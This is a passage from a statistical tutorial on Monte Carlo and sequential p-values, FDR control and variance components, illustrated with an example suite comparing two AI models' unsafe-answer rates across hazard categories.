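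Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, AMT, has an easier target. It tries to recover the list that BH would report after a fixed number of draws, n, for every test. AMT starts with BH's highest threshold, α, and lowers it as tests are found to be clearly above it. It keeps drawing only for tests whose intervals contain the current threshold. Each interval gives a range for what the test's estimated p-value will be after n draws, so it shrinks to a point at n, and AMT never needs more draws than the full simulation.

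AMT reports the same list as the full simulation with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is chosen in advance. Its FDR is therefore at most π₀α + δ, where π₀ is the share of null hypotheses that are true. The number of draws per test grows roughly with √n instead of n, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can use much fewer. For 1,000 tests and n = 10,000, AMT needed about 1,030 draws per test and matched the full list in all 10,000 repetitions.

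The savings grow with the size of the problem. In a study of 404,164 genetic variants and Parkinson's disease, AMT took 1.1 hours, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full simulation would take two months. They could check the result only on smaller parts of the data. On four chromosomes tested separately, AMT used 201 to 314 times fewer draws than the full simulation and found the same variants.

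But the list after n draws is partly random, and AMT reproduces its errors along with its correct decisions. Zhang and colleagues accept this because recovering the ideal list may take an unrealistic number of draws. AMT therefore reduces the computation needed for a fixed simulation without making the results more repeatable.

### A p-value that is valid at every stopping point

Even an analyst who wants only validity can't watch the ordinary Monte Carlo p-value and stop when it looks small. Suppose the analyst tests one true null hypothesis at the 5% level after 19 draws and, if it isn't rejected, again after 39. Without ties, the first check rejects with probability 1/20. The second check adds a rejection when there is exactly one exceedance in the 39 draws and it came in the first 19, which has probability (1/40) × (19/39). The total probability of a false rejection is 6.2%, and a third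 check after 59 draws raises it to 6.8%.

Besag and Clifford proposed a sequential p-value in 1991 that avoids this problem for one stopping rule. The analyst chooses a number h, draws until the hth exceedance, and reports h divided by the number of draws taken. Let n be h/c rounded up. The p-value is at or below c only if the first n − 1 draws contain fewer than h exceedances. By the exchangeability argument for (1 + S)/(1 + B), the probability of this is at most h/n, which is at most c.

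This rule saves draws only when the evidence is weak. With h = 10, a category with an ideal p-value of 0.5 takes about 20 draws, but one with an ideal p-value of 0.0001 takes about 100,000, even though the evidence there is much stronger.

Fischer and colleagues allow the analyst to stop sooner by assuming the worst possible future. Suppose there have been L exceedances in t draws, with L < h. The worst case is that every further draw is an exceedance. The hth would then come after h − L more draws, at draw t + h − L, and the Besag-Clifford p-value would be

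h/(t + h − L).

The actual remaining draws can't be worse than this, so γ is at least t + h − L, and the reported value is never smaller than the final Besag-Clifford p-value. A number that is never smaller than a valid p-value is also a valid p-value. The inequality holds for every sequence of draws, so the simulation can stop for any reason, including the result of another test.

The p-value is h divided by the sum of h and t − L, where t − L is the number of draws that were not exceedances. It starts at 1 and never rises, because it falls with each draw that is not an exceedance, stays the same with each exceedance, and stops changing at the hth exceedance.

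*Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) develops another p-value of this kind. It suggests calling the stopping times "pausing times", because the same analyst or a different one can resume the simulation later and the p-value will still be valid.

### The example suite with h = 10

Suppose 40 of the 200 categories have regressed so clearly that their simulations produce no exceedances. After t draws, each of these 40 has p-value 10/(t + 10). BH's threshold for 40 rejections is 40 × 0.05/200 = 0.01, which the p-values reach at t = 990. BH then rejects all 40 hypotheses, after about a quarter of the 3,999 draws per test in the fixed design.

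The other 160 categories stop much sooner, after about 56 draws each on average if their ideal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No test needs more than 999 draws, because by then it has either ten exceedances or a p-value of at most 0.01. The whole suite takes about 49,000 draws, compared with 799,800 for the fixed design.

With only one regression, the threshold stays at 0.00025 and that category needs 39,990 draws, ten times the minimum for a fixed design. The total still averages only about 58,000 draws, because the other 199 categories again stop early. The extra draws also increase precision. At any threshold c, the method makes the same decision as a fixed simulation with ⌈h/c⌉ − 1 draws, so it automatically uses more draws where the threshold is lower.

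### Testing by betting

*Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) derives a larger family of such p-values from a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each draw on whether it will be an exceedance. If the null hypothesis is true and the odds are fair, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the null hypothesis.

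To set fair odds, suppose the first t − 1 draws contained L exceedances. Together with the observed statistic there are t values, which leave t + 1 gaps where the next draw could fall. Under the null hypothesis every gap is equally likely, and L + 1 of them lie above the observed statistic. The next draw is therefore an exceedance with probability (L + 1)/(t + 1). The gambler's wealth is multiplied by B(1) after an exceedance and by B(0) otherwise, and the bet is fair if

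B(0) × (t − L)/(t + 1) + B(1) × (L + 1)/(t + 1) = 1.

The average wealth then stays at one dollar. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, so the analyst can reject at the 5% level as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars. One divided by the highest wealth so far is an anytime-valid p-value. The current wealth is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

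The simplest strategy bets all the wealth on "no exceedance" at every draw. As long as no exceedance occurs, the wealth grows to 2, 3 and then 4 dollars, and reaches 20 after 19 draws. The first exceedance reduces it to zero. Fischer and Ramdas call this the aggressive strategy, and it is the same as the formula above with h = 1.

Their binomial mixture strategy survives some exceedances. Its wealth after t draws with L exceedances is

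P(X > L)/c,

where X is the number of successes in t + 1 independent trials, each with probability c. If exceedances are clearly rarer than c, then P(X > L) is close to 1 and the wealth approaches 1/c. If they are clearly more common, the wealth approaches zero. With c slightly below α, the strategy eventually rejects every hypothesis whose ideal p-value is below c, and can miss only those between c and α. For α = 0.05 and c = 0.045, it can reject after 50 draws without an exceedance, compared with 19 for h = 1 and 190 for h = 10.

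In Holm or BH, the threshold for one test depends on the results of the others, so the analyst doesn't know α in advance. Fischer and colleagues solve this by running the strategy for every possible level at once, with c equal to a fixed fraction b of the level. The p-value is the smallest level at which the strategy has rejected the null hypothesis. In practice, the software only has to check the level that the correction is currently using.

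The table gives the number of draws that BH needs for categories without exceedances in the example suite. The last row uses the Robbins-Lai intervals with ε = 0.01.

| Method | Draws each, 40 such categories | Draws, one such category |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of draws | 3,999 | 3,999 |
| Anytime-valid, h = 1 | 99 | 3,999 |
| Binomial mixture, b = 0.9 | 254 | 10,232 |
| Anytime-valid, h = 10 | 990 | 39,990 |
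| Agreement guarantee | 1,728 | about 85,000 |

Only the last method guarantees that the 40 rejections are also on the ideal list. The fixed design takes 3,999 draws for each of the 200 categories, while the other methods can stop early for most of them.

Flexibility reduces power. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) contrasts e-values with the combination tests used in clinical trials whose design may change midway. The two are formally equivalent, but combination tests are designed to have a type I error of exactly α, while e-values keep it below α so that the analyst can continue, stop or change the error limit.

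### Which stopping rules are safe with Holm and BH

With anytime-valid p-values, Holm's correction remains valid under any stopping rule. Fischer and colleagues prove this for every monotonic correction that needs no assumption about dependence, a class that also includes Bonferroni and, for FDR control, Benjamini-Yekutieli. Holm's proof requires only that each p-value is valid on its own, and an anytime-valid p-value is valid whenever the analyst stops, even if the decision to stop depends on all the other tests. The analyst can also report each rejection immediately, because the p-values never rise and the correction is monotonic.

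BH needs more care, because its FDR guarantee depends on how the p-values are related. Suppose the analyst stops each test as soon as BH rejects it. If the other categories have small p-values, BH's threshold rises and a given test stops sooner, with a larger p-value than it would otherwise have reached. Early stopping can create negative dependence between p-values that would otherwise be independent.

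Fischer and colleagues prove that stopping for rejection changes neither BH's final list of rejected hypotheses nor its FDR. Once a p-value is below BH's threshold, further draws can only lower it, and the threshold can only rise as other p-values fall. The hypothesis would therefore still be on the list if the analyst had continued.

Stopping for futility means stopping a test's simulation early because the test is unlikely to lead to a rejection. This can change the final list of rejections, but Fischer and colleagues prove that BH still controls the FDR in two cases.

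- The ideal p-values of the true null hypotheses are independent of each other and of the rest, each test has its own independent draws, and each test stops when its own exceedances pass limits fixed in advance.
- The ideal p-values satisfy a slightly stronger version of PRDS, the form of positive dependence that the section on dependence explains, each test has its own independent draws, and the analyst uses h/(t + h − L) and stops for futility only at the hth exceedance.

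The second proof works because the final p-value is at or below a threshold c only if fewer than h exceedances have occurred by one particular draw. For the binomial mixture, the p-value depends on the whole history of exceedances, so the proof fails. PRDS requires that the chance of a high ideal p-value not fall as the limit on the final p-value is loosened, and Fischer and colleagues give an example with three draws in which it does fall. A p-value below a strict limit means that the first draw was not an exceedance, which leaves a 1% chance that the ideal p-value is above 0.9. A looser limit also includes the case in which only the first draw was an exceedance, and the chance falls to 0.91%.

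They expect this effect to be too small to matter, and their simulations support that. With correlations between 0 and 0.9, all their methods kept the FDR below 6%, which is the 10% limit multiplied by the 60% share of true null hypotheses. In a safety suite, where categories often have similar prompts, h/(t + h − L) is the better default with BH because it doesn't rely on the effect being small. Holm is safer still if the dependence could be negative.

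### Savings in practice

In their main simulations, Fischer and colleagues tested 1,000 hypotheses, 40% of them false, with BH at 10% and at most 10,000 draws per test. The h = 10 method and the binomial mixture with b = 0.9 both used about 200 draws per test. They had nearly the same power as a fixed simulation with 10,000 draws and substantially more than one with 200. AMT needed more draws than either method and found fewer of the false hypotheses.

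The two methods reject hypotheses at different points in the simulation. In one run, the h = 10 method made all 304 of its rejections at draw 328, so stopping just before that would have produced none. The binomial mixture made 305 rejections, more than three quarters of them within 180 draws, but a few took up to 10,000. The mixture suits evaluations where each draw is slow and the team wants to start investigating the clearest regressions immediately.

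Fischer and colleagues also reanalysed a brain-imaging study with more than 150,000 tests and 1,000 stored draws for each. They applied BH at 1%, choosing h = 3 and b = 0.6 to use fewer draws.

| Method | Hypotheses rejected | Average draws per test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of draws | 62.8% | 1,000 |
| AMT | 62.3% | 687 |
| Anytime-valid, h = 3 | 62.7% | 411 |
| Binomial mixture, b = 0.6 | 62.2% | 245 |
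| Anytime-valid, h = 1 | 61.9% | 138 |

The original study happened to have many strong effects. If fewer than about 10% of the p-values had been small, BH's threshold would have been below the smallest p-value that 1,000 draws can give, so BH could not have rejected anything. With the anytime-valid methods, sampling could have continued past 1,000 draws for the promising tests.

In a comparison of 54,591 genes between two types of fat tissue, a fixed simulation took three days and 14 hours and rejected 56.4% of the null hypotheses. The anytime-valid method with h = 15 took three and a half minutes and rejected 56.9%. Much of the difference in time is because the fixed simulation used about 2.7 million draws per gene, but Fischer and colleagues had also written their own method in C++ for speed.

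### A valid list can differ from the ideal one

The percentages in these studies are close, but they don't show whether a second run would reject the same hypotheses. The ten p-values from the earlier sections show how much a valid list of rejections can differ from the ideal list, which has six.

With h = 10, BH can make all six rejections only if each of the six tests has at most nine exceedances in its first 333 draws. The first two tests almost certainly meet this condition. For the others, with ideal p-values of 0.016, 0.022, 0.027 and 0.0295, the probabilities of meeting it are 96%, 80%, 59% and 48%. If the draws are independent between tests, BH gives the ideal list in only about 21% of runs, and nearly all the other runs give a shorter list.

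The FDR guarantee still holds if the tests are independent, because it averages over new data as well as new draws. In a single test at the 5% level with h = 10, 24% of runs give a category with an ideal p-value of 0.06 at most nine exceedances in 199 draws, so it is rejected. When the null hypothesis is true, missed rejections at ideal p-values just below 0.05 offset these extra rejections just above it, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%.

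Increasing h makes the list more stable, but slowly. The relative error of the p-value is about 1/√h, or 32% for h = 10 and 10% for h = 100, but the sixth p-value, 0.0295, is less than 2% below its threshold of 0.030. An unstable list is acceptable in an internal search for regressions because the team will check each flag anyway. If a flag blocks a release, or an outside auditor has to reproduce the result, the agreement guarantee justifies the extra draws. The analyst can compute anytime-valid p-values and confidence sequences from the same simulation, using the p-values for the first report and the confidence sequences to identify the decisions that more draws could still change.

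### Collecting more data instead of more draws

More draws bring a p-value closer to its ideal value, but only new answers from the models can make weak evidence stronger. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, study how to choose which hypothesis to collect data for next. In the suite, this would mean dividing a fixed number of graded answers in favor of the most informative categories, instead of collecting 250 per model in each.

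The e-PS method keeps an e-value for each hypothesis and multiplies it by a new factor whenever new data arrive for that hypothesis. For example, an analyst could run the old and new models once each on a new prompt. The factor is 1.5 if only the new model's answer is unsafe, 0.5 if only the old model's is, and 1 otherwise. If the models are interchangeable, the first two cases are equally likely, so the average factor is 1.

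The e-BH procedure then uses the e-values to choose which hypotheses to reject. With K hypotheses, it finds the largest k for which at least k of them have e-values of K/(αk) or more, and rejects those. For example, rejecting 40 of 200 categories at α = 5% requires each of the 40 to have an e-value of at least 100. Unlike BH, e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests.

To choose the next hypothesis to sample, e-PS takes each e-value's growth rate per observation, adds random noise that is larger for hypotheses with fewer observations, and picks the hypothesis with the highest total. It never samples a hypothesis it has already rejected, and Lin and colleagues prove that it therefore never withdraws a rejection. The FDR guarantee holds no matter when the analyst stops.

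One experiment compared ways of finding watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify machine-written text, in sets of 500 texts from a small language model. For the same number of words read, e-PS found more of the watermarked texts than random sampling did. A greedy rule that always sampled the text with the highest e-value was faster at first, because it quickly confirmed the obvious cases, but e-PS later overtook it.

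Deciding when to stop requires more care with e-values than with the anytime-valid p-values above. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) explains that an e-value that is valid when the decision to stop uses only its own test's data can be invalid when the decision uses data from all the tests. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring each new factor to average at most 1 given everything observed so far in every test. In a safety suite, the analyst would have to check this condition whenever results in one category help predict those in another.

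The e-value method also loses some power. If only the new model is unsafe on nine prompts and only the old model is unsafe on one, the e-value in the example is 1.5⁹ × 0.5, or 19.2, just short of the 20 needed to reject a single hypothesis at 5%. The coin-toss calculation for the same ten prompts gives a p-value of 0.011. Adaptive collection is therefore most attractive when graded answers are expensive and a few categories are likely to need far more of them than the rest.

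## Pooling and sharing simulated draws between tests

Early stopping saves draws in categories that are clearly unchanged, but every test still needs its own draws. This is expensive when each draw requires rerunning a model. On the example suite, the earlier estimate of $200,000 for 3,999 reruns of the predecessor is $50 per rerun, and each rerun gives one draw for every category.

Nineteen runs would cost only $950. But with 19 draws, no category's p-value can fall below 1/20, so BH at the 5% level could reject a hypothesis only if all 200 p-values equaled 1/20. Two methods make better use of the same simulations. One compares each category's statistic with the draws from all the categories, and the other uses the same simulated sample for all the tests.

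### Pooling the draws

Each of the 200 categories has one observed statistic and 19 simulated draws, which makes 4,000 values in total. A category's pooled p-value is the share of these values that are at or above its observed statistic. The smallest possible pooled p-value is 1/4,000, or 0.00025, which equals BH's first threshold for 200 tests at the 5% level.

The pool includes the observed statistics, so the kth largest of them has a p-value of at least k/4,000, which is also BH's threshold at rank k. BH therefore rejects only the categories whose statistics exceed all 3,800 draws. With 18 draws per test, it could never reject anything. *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance* (Ignatiadis and Roquain, 2026) gives this argument for sign flips and similar tests. With 99 draws per test, at a cost of $4,950, BH can reject k categories if at most 4k draws reach the kth largest observed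 statistic.

Pooled p-values are not valid one by one. They are what Barber and Samworth (2026), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, call compound p-values, which are valid only on average. For m tests, the definition is

Σ P(p_i ≤ t) ≤ mt for every t between 0 and 1,

where the sum runs over the true null hypotheses. With ordinary p-values, each term of the sum is at most t. With compound p-values, one true null hypothesis can have a small p-value far too often if the others have one rarely enough.

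Pooling satisfies the definition if the categories are independent and no values tie. If we know the 20 values in each category but not which one is the observed value, then in an unchanged category each of the 20 is equally likely to be the observed one. The pooled p-value is at or below t if the observed value is among the top 4,000t in the pool. If n of those top values belong to the category, the probability of this is n/20. Over all categories, the n's add up to at most 4,000t, so the probabilities add up to at most 200t, which is mt. The argument works even if the categories have very different null distributions.

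### What BH guarantees with compound p-values

The table shows what is known about BH's FDR with compound p-values, with figures for 200 tests at α = 0.05.

| Situation | FDR | In the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | at most 1.93α | 9.7% |
| Independent, worst example given | 7α/6 | 5.8% |
| Independent, all null hypotheses true | at most α + 2α² | 5.5% |
| Positively dependent (PRDS), worst example given | of order α log m | at least 16% |
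| Any dependence | at most α(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) | 29% |

Barber and Samworth give an example in which the FDR is 7α/6. Scaled to the suite, it has 28 false null hypotheses, 19 with p-values of 0.005 and nine with p-values of 0.0075. One true null hypothesis always has a p-value of 0.005, and another has a p-value of 0.0075 half the time and 1 otherwise. All the others have a p-value of 1. BH rejects 30 hypotheses, two of them falsely, when the varying p-value is 0.0075, and 20, one of them falsely, when it is 1. BH therefore falsely rejects the same hypothesis every time, even though the FDR is only 5.8%.

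An analyst who needs a 5% guarantee under independence can run BH at 0.05/1.93, which requires at least 38 draws per test. Ignatiadis and Roquain also give slightly larger pooled p-values that keep the FDR at or below α. Alternatively, the analyst can calculate a tighter bound. Barber and Samworth show that the FDR is at most α/(1 − γ) if every true null hypothesis has a probability of at most γ of getting a p-value of α or less. With pooled draws, the analyst can find the share of each category's values that falls in the top 5% of the pool and use the largest share as γ.

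Barber and Samworth tried pooling on records of online articles that had appeared under several headlines. For each article, they tested whether headlines containing a digit got more clicks. The 3,893 articles with both kinds of headline had a median of six headlines each, which allows too few rearrangements for a very small p-value. The table gives the number of null hypotheses that BH rejected.

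| BH level | All articles, separate | All articles, pooled | More than five headlines, separate | More than five headlines, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 57 | 0 | 36 |

Pooling led to discoveries where separate tests led to none, but only at levels that few safety evaluators would accept. At a level of 0.2, the FDR is guaranteed to be at most 39%, and at 0.5, at most 97%.

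### The weakest rejection on the list

The FDR averages over all rejections, so strong rejections can hide a weak one. *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis, 2026) studies the boundary FDR, the probability that the rejection with the largest p-value is false. It is closely related to the local FDR, the share of true nulls among hypotheses with p-values near a given value.

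In one of their examples, 20 of 100 tests have p-values of zero, and the other 80 are true null hypotheses with evenly spread p-values. BH at the 5% level has an FDR of 4%, but the probability that its last rejection is false (the boundary FDR) is about 57%. They then convert the p-values to compound p-values by dividing one of the 80 null p-values by 80 and setting the other 79 to 1. The FDR is still 4%, but the boundary FDR rises to 84%.

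The support-line procedure limits this error. BH rejects up to the last rank at which p(k) is on or below the line αk/m, whereas the support-line procedure stops at the rank where p(k) is furthest below that line. In the example, the support-line procedure's boundary FDR is 4% with either set of p-values. For the ten p-values from the earlier sections, it rejects two hypotheses and BH rejects six, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.003, is 0.007 below the line and the sixth, 0.0295, is only 0.0005 below it.

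With compound p-values, the support-line procedure needs a stricter condition that limits how often true null hypotheses produce each possible p-value, not just how often they produce one below a threshold. Pooled Monte Carlo p-values meet this condition if the tests are independent and no values tie. The boundary FDR is then at most α/(1 − γ), but no fixed multiple of α bounds it in every case. With 200 tests at the 5% level, of which 190 have false null hypotheses, the boundary FDR can be 40% or more. With only 19 draws per test, no p-value can be below the line, so the support-line procedure and BH reject the same categories.

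Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis applied the procedure to 20,989 genes, measured in three control samples and nine treated ones. There are only 220 ways to choose which three of the twelve samples are controls, so separate permutation tests gave no rejections at the 1% level. Pooling gave 1,222 rejections, with a boundary FDR bound of about 1.04%. That bound assumes the genes are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that gene measurements are often correlated. Under weak dependence, they prove only a limiting result about the local FDR at the cut-off as the number of tests grows.

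### One simulated sample for every test

If every test has the same null distribution, the analyst can simulate one set of n draws and use it to compute the usual Monte Carlo p-value for each test. Biscio, Mazoyer and Vejling (2025) call this conformal multiple Monte Carlo testing in *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control*.

Each of these p-values is valid on its own, but they are dependent. If the sample contains unusually large draws, they all rise together. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) notes that this dependence is positive in the sense that BH requires, at least in the standard setting with independent data.

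The main condition is exchangeability. Swapping the simulated data sets with each other or with those of the true null hypotheses must not change their joint distribution given the data for the false null hypotheses. The scoring method must also treat all the data sets alike, and no scores may be tied. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) proves that BH then has an FDR of at most α times the share of true null hypotheses. With n draws in total and m tests, the FDR equals this product if α(n + 1)/m is a whole number. For 200 tests at the 5% level, 3,999 draws in total would be enough, instead of 3,999 per test.

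Biscio and colleagues show that Hochberg's procedure also controls the FWER under these conditions. In their simulations on patterns of points, with ten tests and 2,500 draws in total, the tests had more power in nearly every setting when they shared all the draws than when each had 250 of its own. Increasing the number of tests from 6 to 30 greatly reduced power when the draws were split but hardly affected it when they were shared.

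They also analysed the positions of sweat glands in people with suspected or diagnosed nerve damage. They had only four healthy controls, so they had to simulate the null sample from a model fitted to those four. With one model, they rejected the null hypothesis for all ten patients at the 5% level. Another model generally gave fewer rejections, and a large shared sample can't correct for simulating the wrong null distribution.

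### Hazard categories differ in their noise

Suppose 20 categories in the example suite have a baseline unsafe rate of 20% and the other 180 have a rate of 1%. With 250 independent answers per model, the difference in observed unsafe rates between two equally unsafe models has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points in the first group and 0.9 in the second.

Sharing a single sample of simulated draws between categories with different amounts of noise breaks exchangeability. If the analyst simulates 3,999 draws from a 1% category, the largest will be around 3 percentage points. An unchanged 20% category exceeds that by chance nearly one time in five, so the 20 noisy categories would produce about four false alarms at the smallest possible p-value.

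Pooling fails less severely. The p-values remain compound, but they are not valid for the individual categories. Nearly all the largest draws come from the noisy categories, so an unchanged noisy category has about a 10% chance of a pooled p-value of 0.01 or less. With many draws, γ is about 0.31 and the FDR is at most about 7%. The bigger problem is missed regressions. For a 1% category to be the only rejection, its unsafe rate would have to rise by roughly 10 points, compared with about 3 if it used only its own draws.

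The analyst can remedy this by putting the categories on a common scale before pooling. Barber and Samworth's method lets the analyst subtract the mean of each category's 20 values and divide by their standard deviation, because neither depends on which value is the observed one. In the headline study, they used 1 minus the p-value from a standard test for two proportions as the statistic, which also puts articles of different sizes on one scale. Standardising helps less with a single shared sample, because rare and common unsafe answers still give distributions of different shapes.

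A standard error based on only a few differing prompts is unreliable, so Ignatiadis and Roquain combine each test's variance with a typical variance estimated from all the tests. To keep the FDR guarantee, they estimate the typical variance only from quantities that sign flips leave unchanged, such as the sizes of the differences. Combining the variances changes the ranking between categories. This affects pooled p-values, which preserve that ranking, but not sign-flip p-values computed separately for each category.

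Pooling can also help when compute doesn't limit the number of draws. If two models differ on only ten prompts in a category, the category's sign-flip p-value can't be below 1/1024 when computed from its own draws alone, but it can be when computed from pooled draws.

### One run feeds every category

Each rerun of the predecessor produces one draw for each of the 200 categories. Sharing a run this way does no harm if the model and the judge handle every prompt independently. But if the judge is stricter throughout one run, all 200 statistics from that run shift together.

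This breaks the independence between categories that the 1.93α bound for pooling requires, so the bound no longer applies. If all the null hypotheses are true and whole runs are interchangeable, the p-values are still compound by the counting argument, but the only general limit on the FDR is then 29%. With real regressions, there is no proof that the p-values remain compound.

The bound can still fail when the p-values are positively dependent. Barber and Samworth's counterexample divides the tests into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all the tests in a block have the same p-value. With 200 tests at the 5% level, there is room for 19 such blocks, and the FDR is at least 16%. The example is contrived, but a safety suite could plausibly include groups of related hazards whose p-values rise and fall together.

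A run-wide shift also breaks the exchangeability that a single shared sample requires, even if all the categories have the same null distribution. The 200 observed statistics all come from one run of the new model, while the simulated draws come from other runs. Each p-value can still be valid on its own, in which case Holm's correction is still valid, but BH loses its exact FDR guarantee.

A shared sample is better suited to testing many models on the same prompts. Suppose 31 services claim to host the same open model, and an auditor compares answers from each service with one fixed set of reference answers. Comparing fresh samples from the original model with the same reference set gives the null distribution for all 31 tests. If the services answer independently, 619 null samples in total, rather than 619 for each service, are enough for BH to reject a single service at the 5% level.

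For the example suite, pooling is most useful as a first screen. An evaluator could make 99 reruns for $4,950, pool the standardised statistics, and collect fresh answers from both models in the categories that the pooled p-values flag. With 20 flagged categories, Holm's first threshold is 0.0025, so each category needs at least 399 new draws, which adds about $2,000 in total. The second stage doesn't use the pooled p-values, so its FWER guarantee holds even if the screen's assumptions fail, provided the new draws are valid.

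## Rerunning the model is not the same as adding draws

Running the models again produces new answers and therefore a new ideal p-value. In the sign-flip example, the ideal p-value was 31/1024, or 0.030, and changing a single grade out of 500 could have raised or lowered it. If the new model had given one fewer unsafe answer on a prompt where it gave one more than the old model, the ideal p-value would have been 24/512, or 0.047. If it had given one more unsafe answer on a prompt where the two models were tied, the ideal p-value would have been 39/2048, or 0.019.

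A colleague can check the result by reanalysing the same transcripts with fresh coin tosses or by running both models again. The agreement guarantee covers only the reanalysis. A rerun produces a new data set with its own ideal list of rejections, which can differ from the ideal list for the original data even if the procedure keeps the FDR below 5% in both cases.

A rerun on the same prompts also supports a narrower conclusion than a rerun on new ones. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the comparison of generalized accuracy has to account for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

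### Items, answers and grades

Suppose a category has N prompts, each model answers every prompt K times, and the judge grades every answer G times. If the prompts, answers and gradings are all independent, the variance of the difference in unsafe rates is

σ²_items/N + σ²_answers/(NK) + σ²_grades/(NKG).

σ²_items measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt. The other two terms measure the variation among answers to the same prompt and among gradings of the same answer, each summed over both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly splits a score into a question's mean and a random component, and Wang extends the split to pairs of models.

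More prompts reduce all three terms, more answers per prompt reduce the last two, and more gradings reduce only the last. The number of draws, B, isn't in the formula, because it affects only the error of the estimated p-value. Anand's version for several judges adds a term for a judge's consistent preference for one model. More prompts don't reduce that term, as the section on graders discusses.

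For example, suppose the new model is unsafe 40% of the time on ten of a category's 50 prompts, the old model is unsafe 20% of the time on the same ten, and neither is ever unsafe on the rest. The average unsafe rates are then 8% and 4%. The table gives the standard error of the difference between these rates, in percentage points. The total standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares of its two parts.

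| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Items | Answers and grading | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The last two rows require the same number of answers, so new prompts are the better choice if the team can write good ones. Using a hundred times as many draws would not change any of the rows.

Judges that differ greatly in consistency can produce the same unsafe rates. A judge that always gives the same answer the same verdict adds no noise. But if every unsafe mark comes from a borderline answer that the judge marks unsafe half the time, grading causes three quarters of the variance in the "answers and grading" column, and grading each answer three times would halve the column's total variance. With only one grading per answer, the evaluator can't tell these two cases apart.

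The five answers per prompt are enough to separate the item part from the rest. The obvious estimate of σ²_items, the variance of the 50 observed differences, is too high, because averages of five answers differ by chance even when the models are identical. Wang subtracts the excess:

σ²_items ≈ variance of the observed differences − (s²_new + s²_old)/K,

where s² is a model's average sample variance within a prompt. In a test with five answers per question from MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

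### Measured sizes of the parts

In comparisons between two models, sampling answers often contributes more noise than choosing items. Wang found that on MATH500 the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from sampling answers. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it was about a sixth as large. The split also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, sampling answers contributed more noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of items contributed more at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

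Studies of a single model's score attribute more of the variance to items than comparisons of two models do, because a comparison cancels the item difficulty that the two models share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes about 80% of the variance of the average MMLU score to differences between questions. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between scenarios were the largest component of variance for single observations on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. Answer noise fell as models became more capable, so Wang's ratios may not hold for the strongest models.

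Messing also analysed AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four models. Items accounted for 20.8% of the variance of the average, and repeated gradings by the same judge for less than 0.5%. Most of the rest came from differences between judges. Each item was a prompt together with one response, so the 20.8% combines the first two terms of the formula. The small figure for repeated gradings is consistent with the 44.7% in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, because the 44.7% concerns single scores and averaging over many responses removes most of that noise.

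*Office Comprehension Benchmark* collects three answers per question and grades each one three times, which separates variation in the answers from variation in the grading. The standard deviation from answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times that from grading, so answers contributed roughly 2.6 to 9.6 times as much variance.

Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and that classifying each prompt from a single answer got 7.6% of prompts wrong. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so a safety team should estimate the split from the answers in its own evaluation.

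### How often a rerun rejects again

Consider a category with an ideal p-value of 0.0001. This corresponds to a z-score, the number of standard errors above zero, of 3.72. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00025 corresponds to 3.48. If answers and grading cause half of the variance, the z-score varies between reruns on the same prompts with a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.7. If we take the observed 3.72 as the average over many reruns, a rerun rejects with probability

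Φ((3.72 − 3.48)/0.7) = Φ(0.34) ≈ 63%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An analyst who reanalyses the original transcripts with 39,999 draws per test rejects about 99% of the time. A million draws would make that practically certain, but the chance that a rerun rejects would still be 63%.

Even 63% is probably too high, because a category that passes a strict threshold usually does so partly by luck. If the average over reruns is 3.0, the probability falls to 25%. Kotawala warns against using power computed at the observed effect to argue that a ranking is true or false. The 63% likewise measures only how repeatable a result of this size would be, not whether the regression is real.

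The effect on a whole list is larger. If ten categories all had this z-score and their answers were independent, a rerun would reject about six of them on average, and all ten only 1% of the time.

For an 80% chance of a second rejection, the average z-score must be 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold. The required average is 4.07 for a rerun on the same prompts and 4.32 for a rerun on new prompts, where the standard deviation is 1. Collecting more answers per prompt makes a second rejection much more likely. With 25 answers per prompt instead of five in both runs, the same effect would have an average z-score of 4.80 with a standard deviation of 0.41 on the same prompts, and a rerun would reject more than 99.9% of the time.

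### Reruns as the draws

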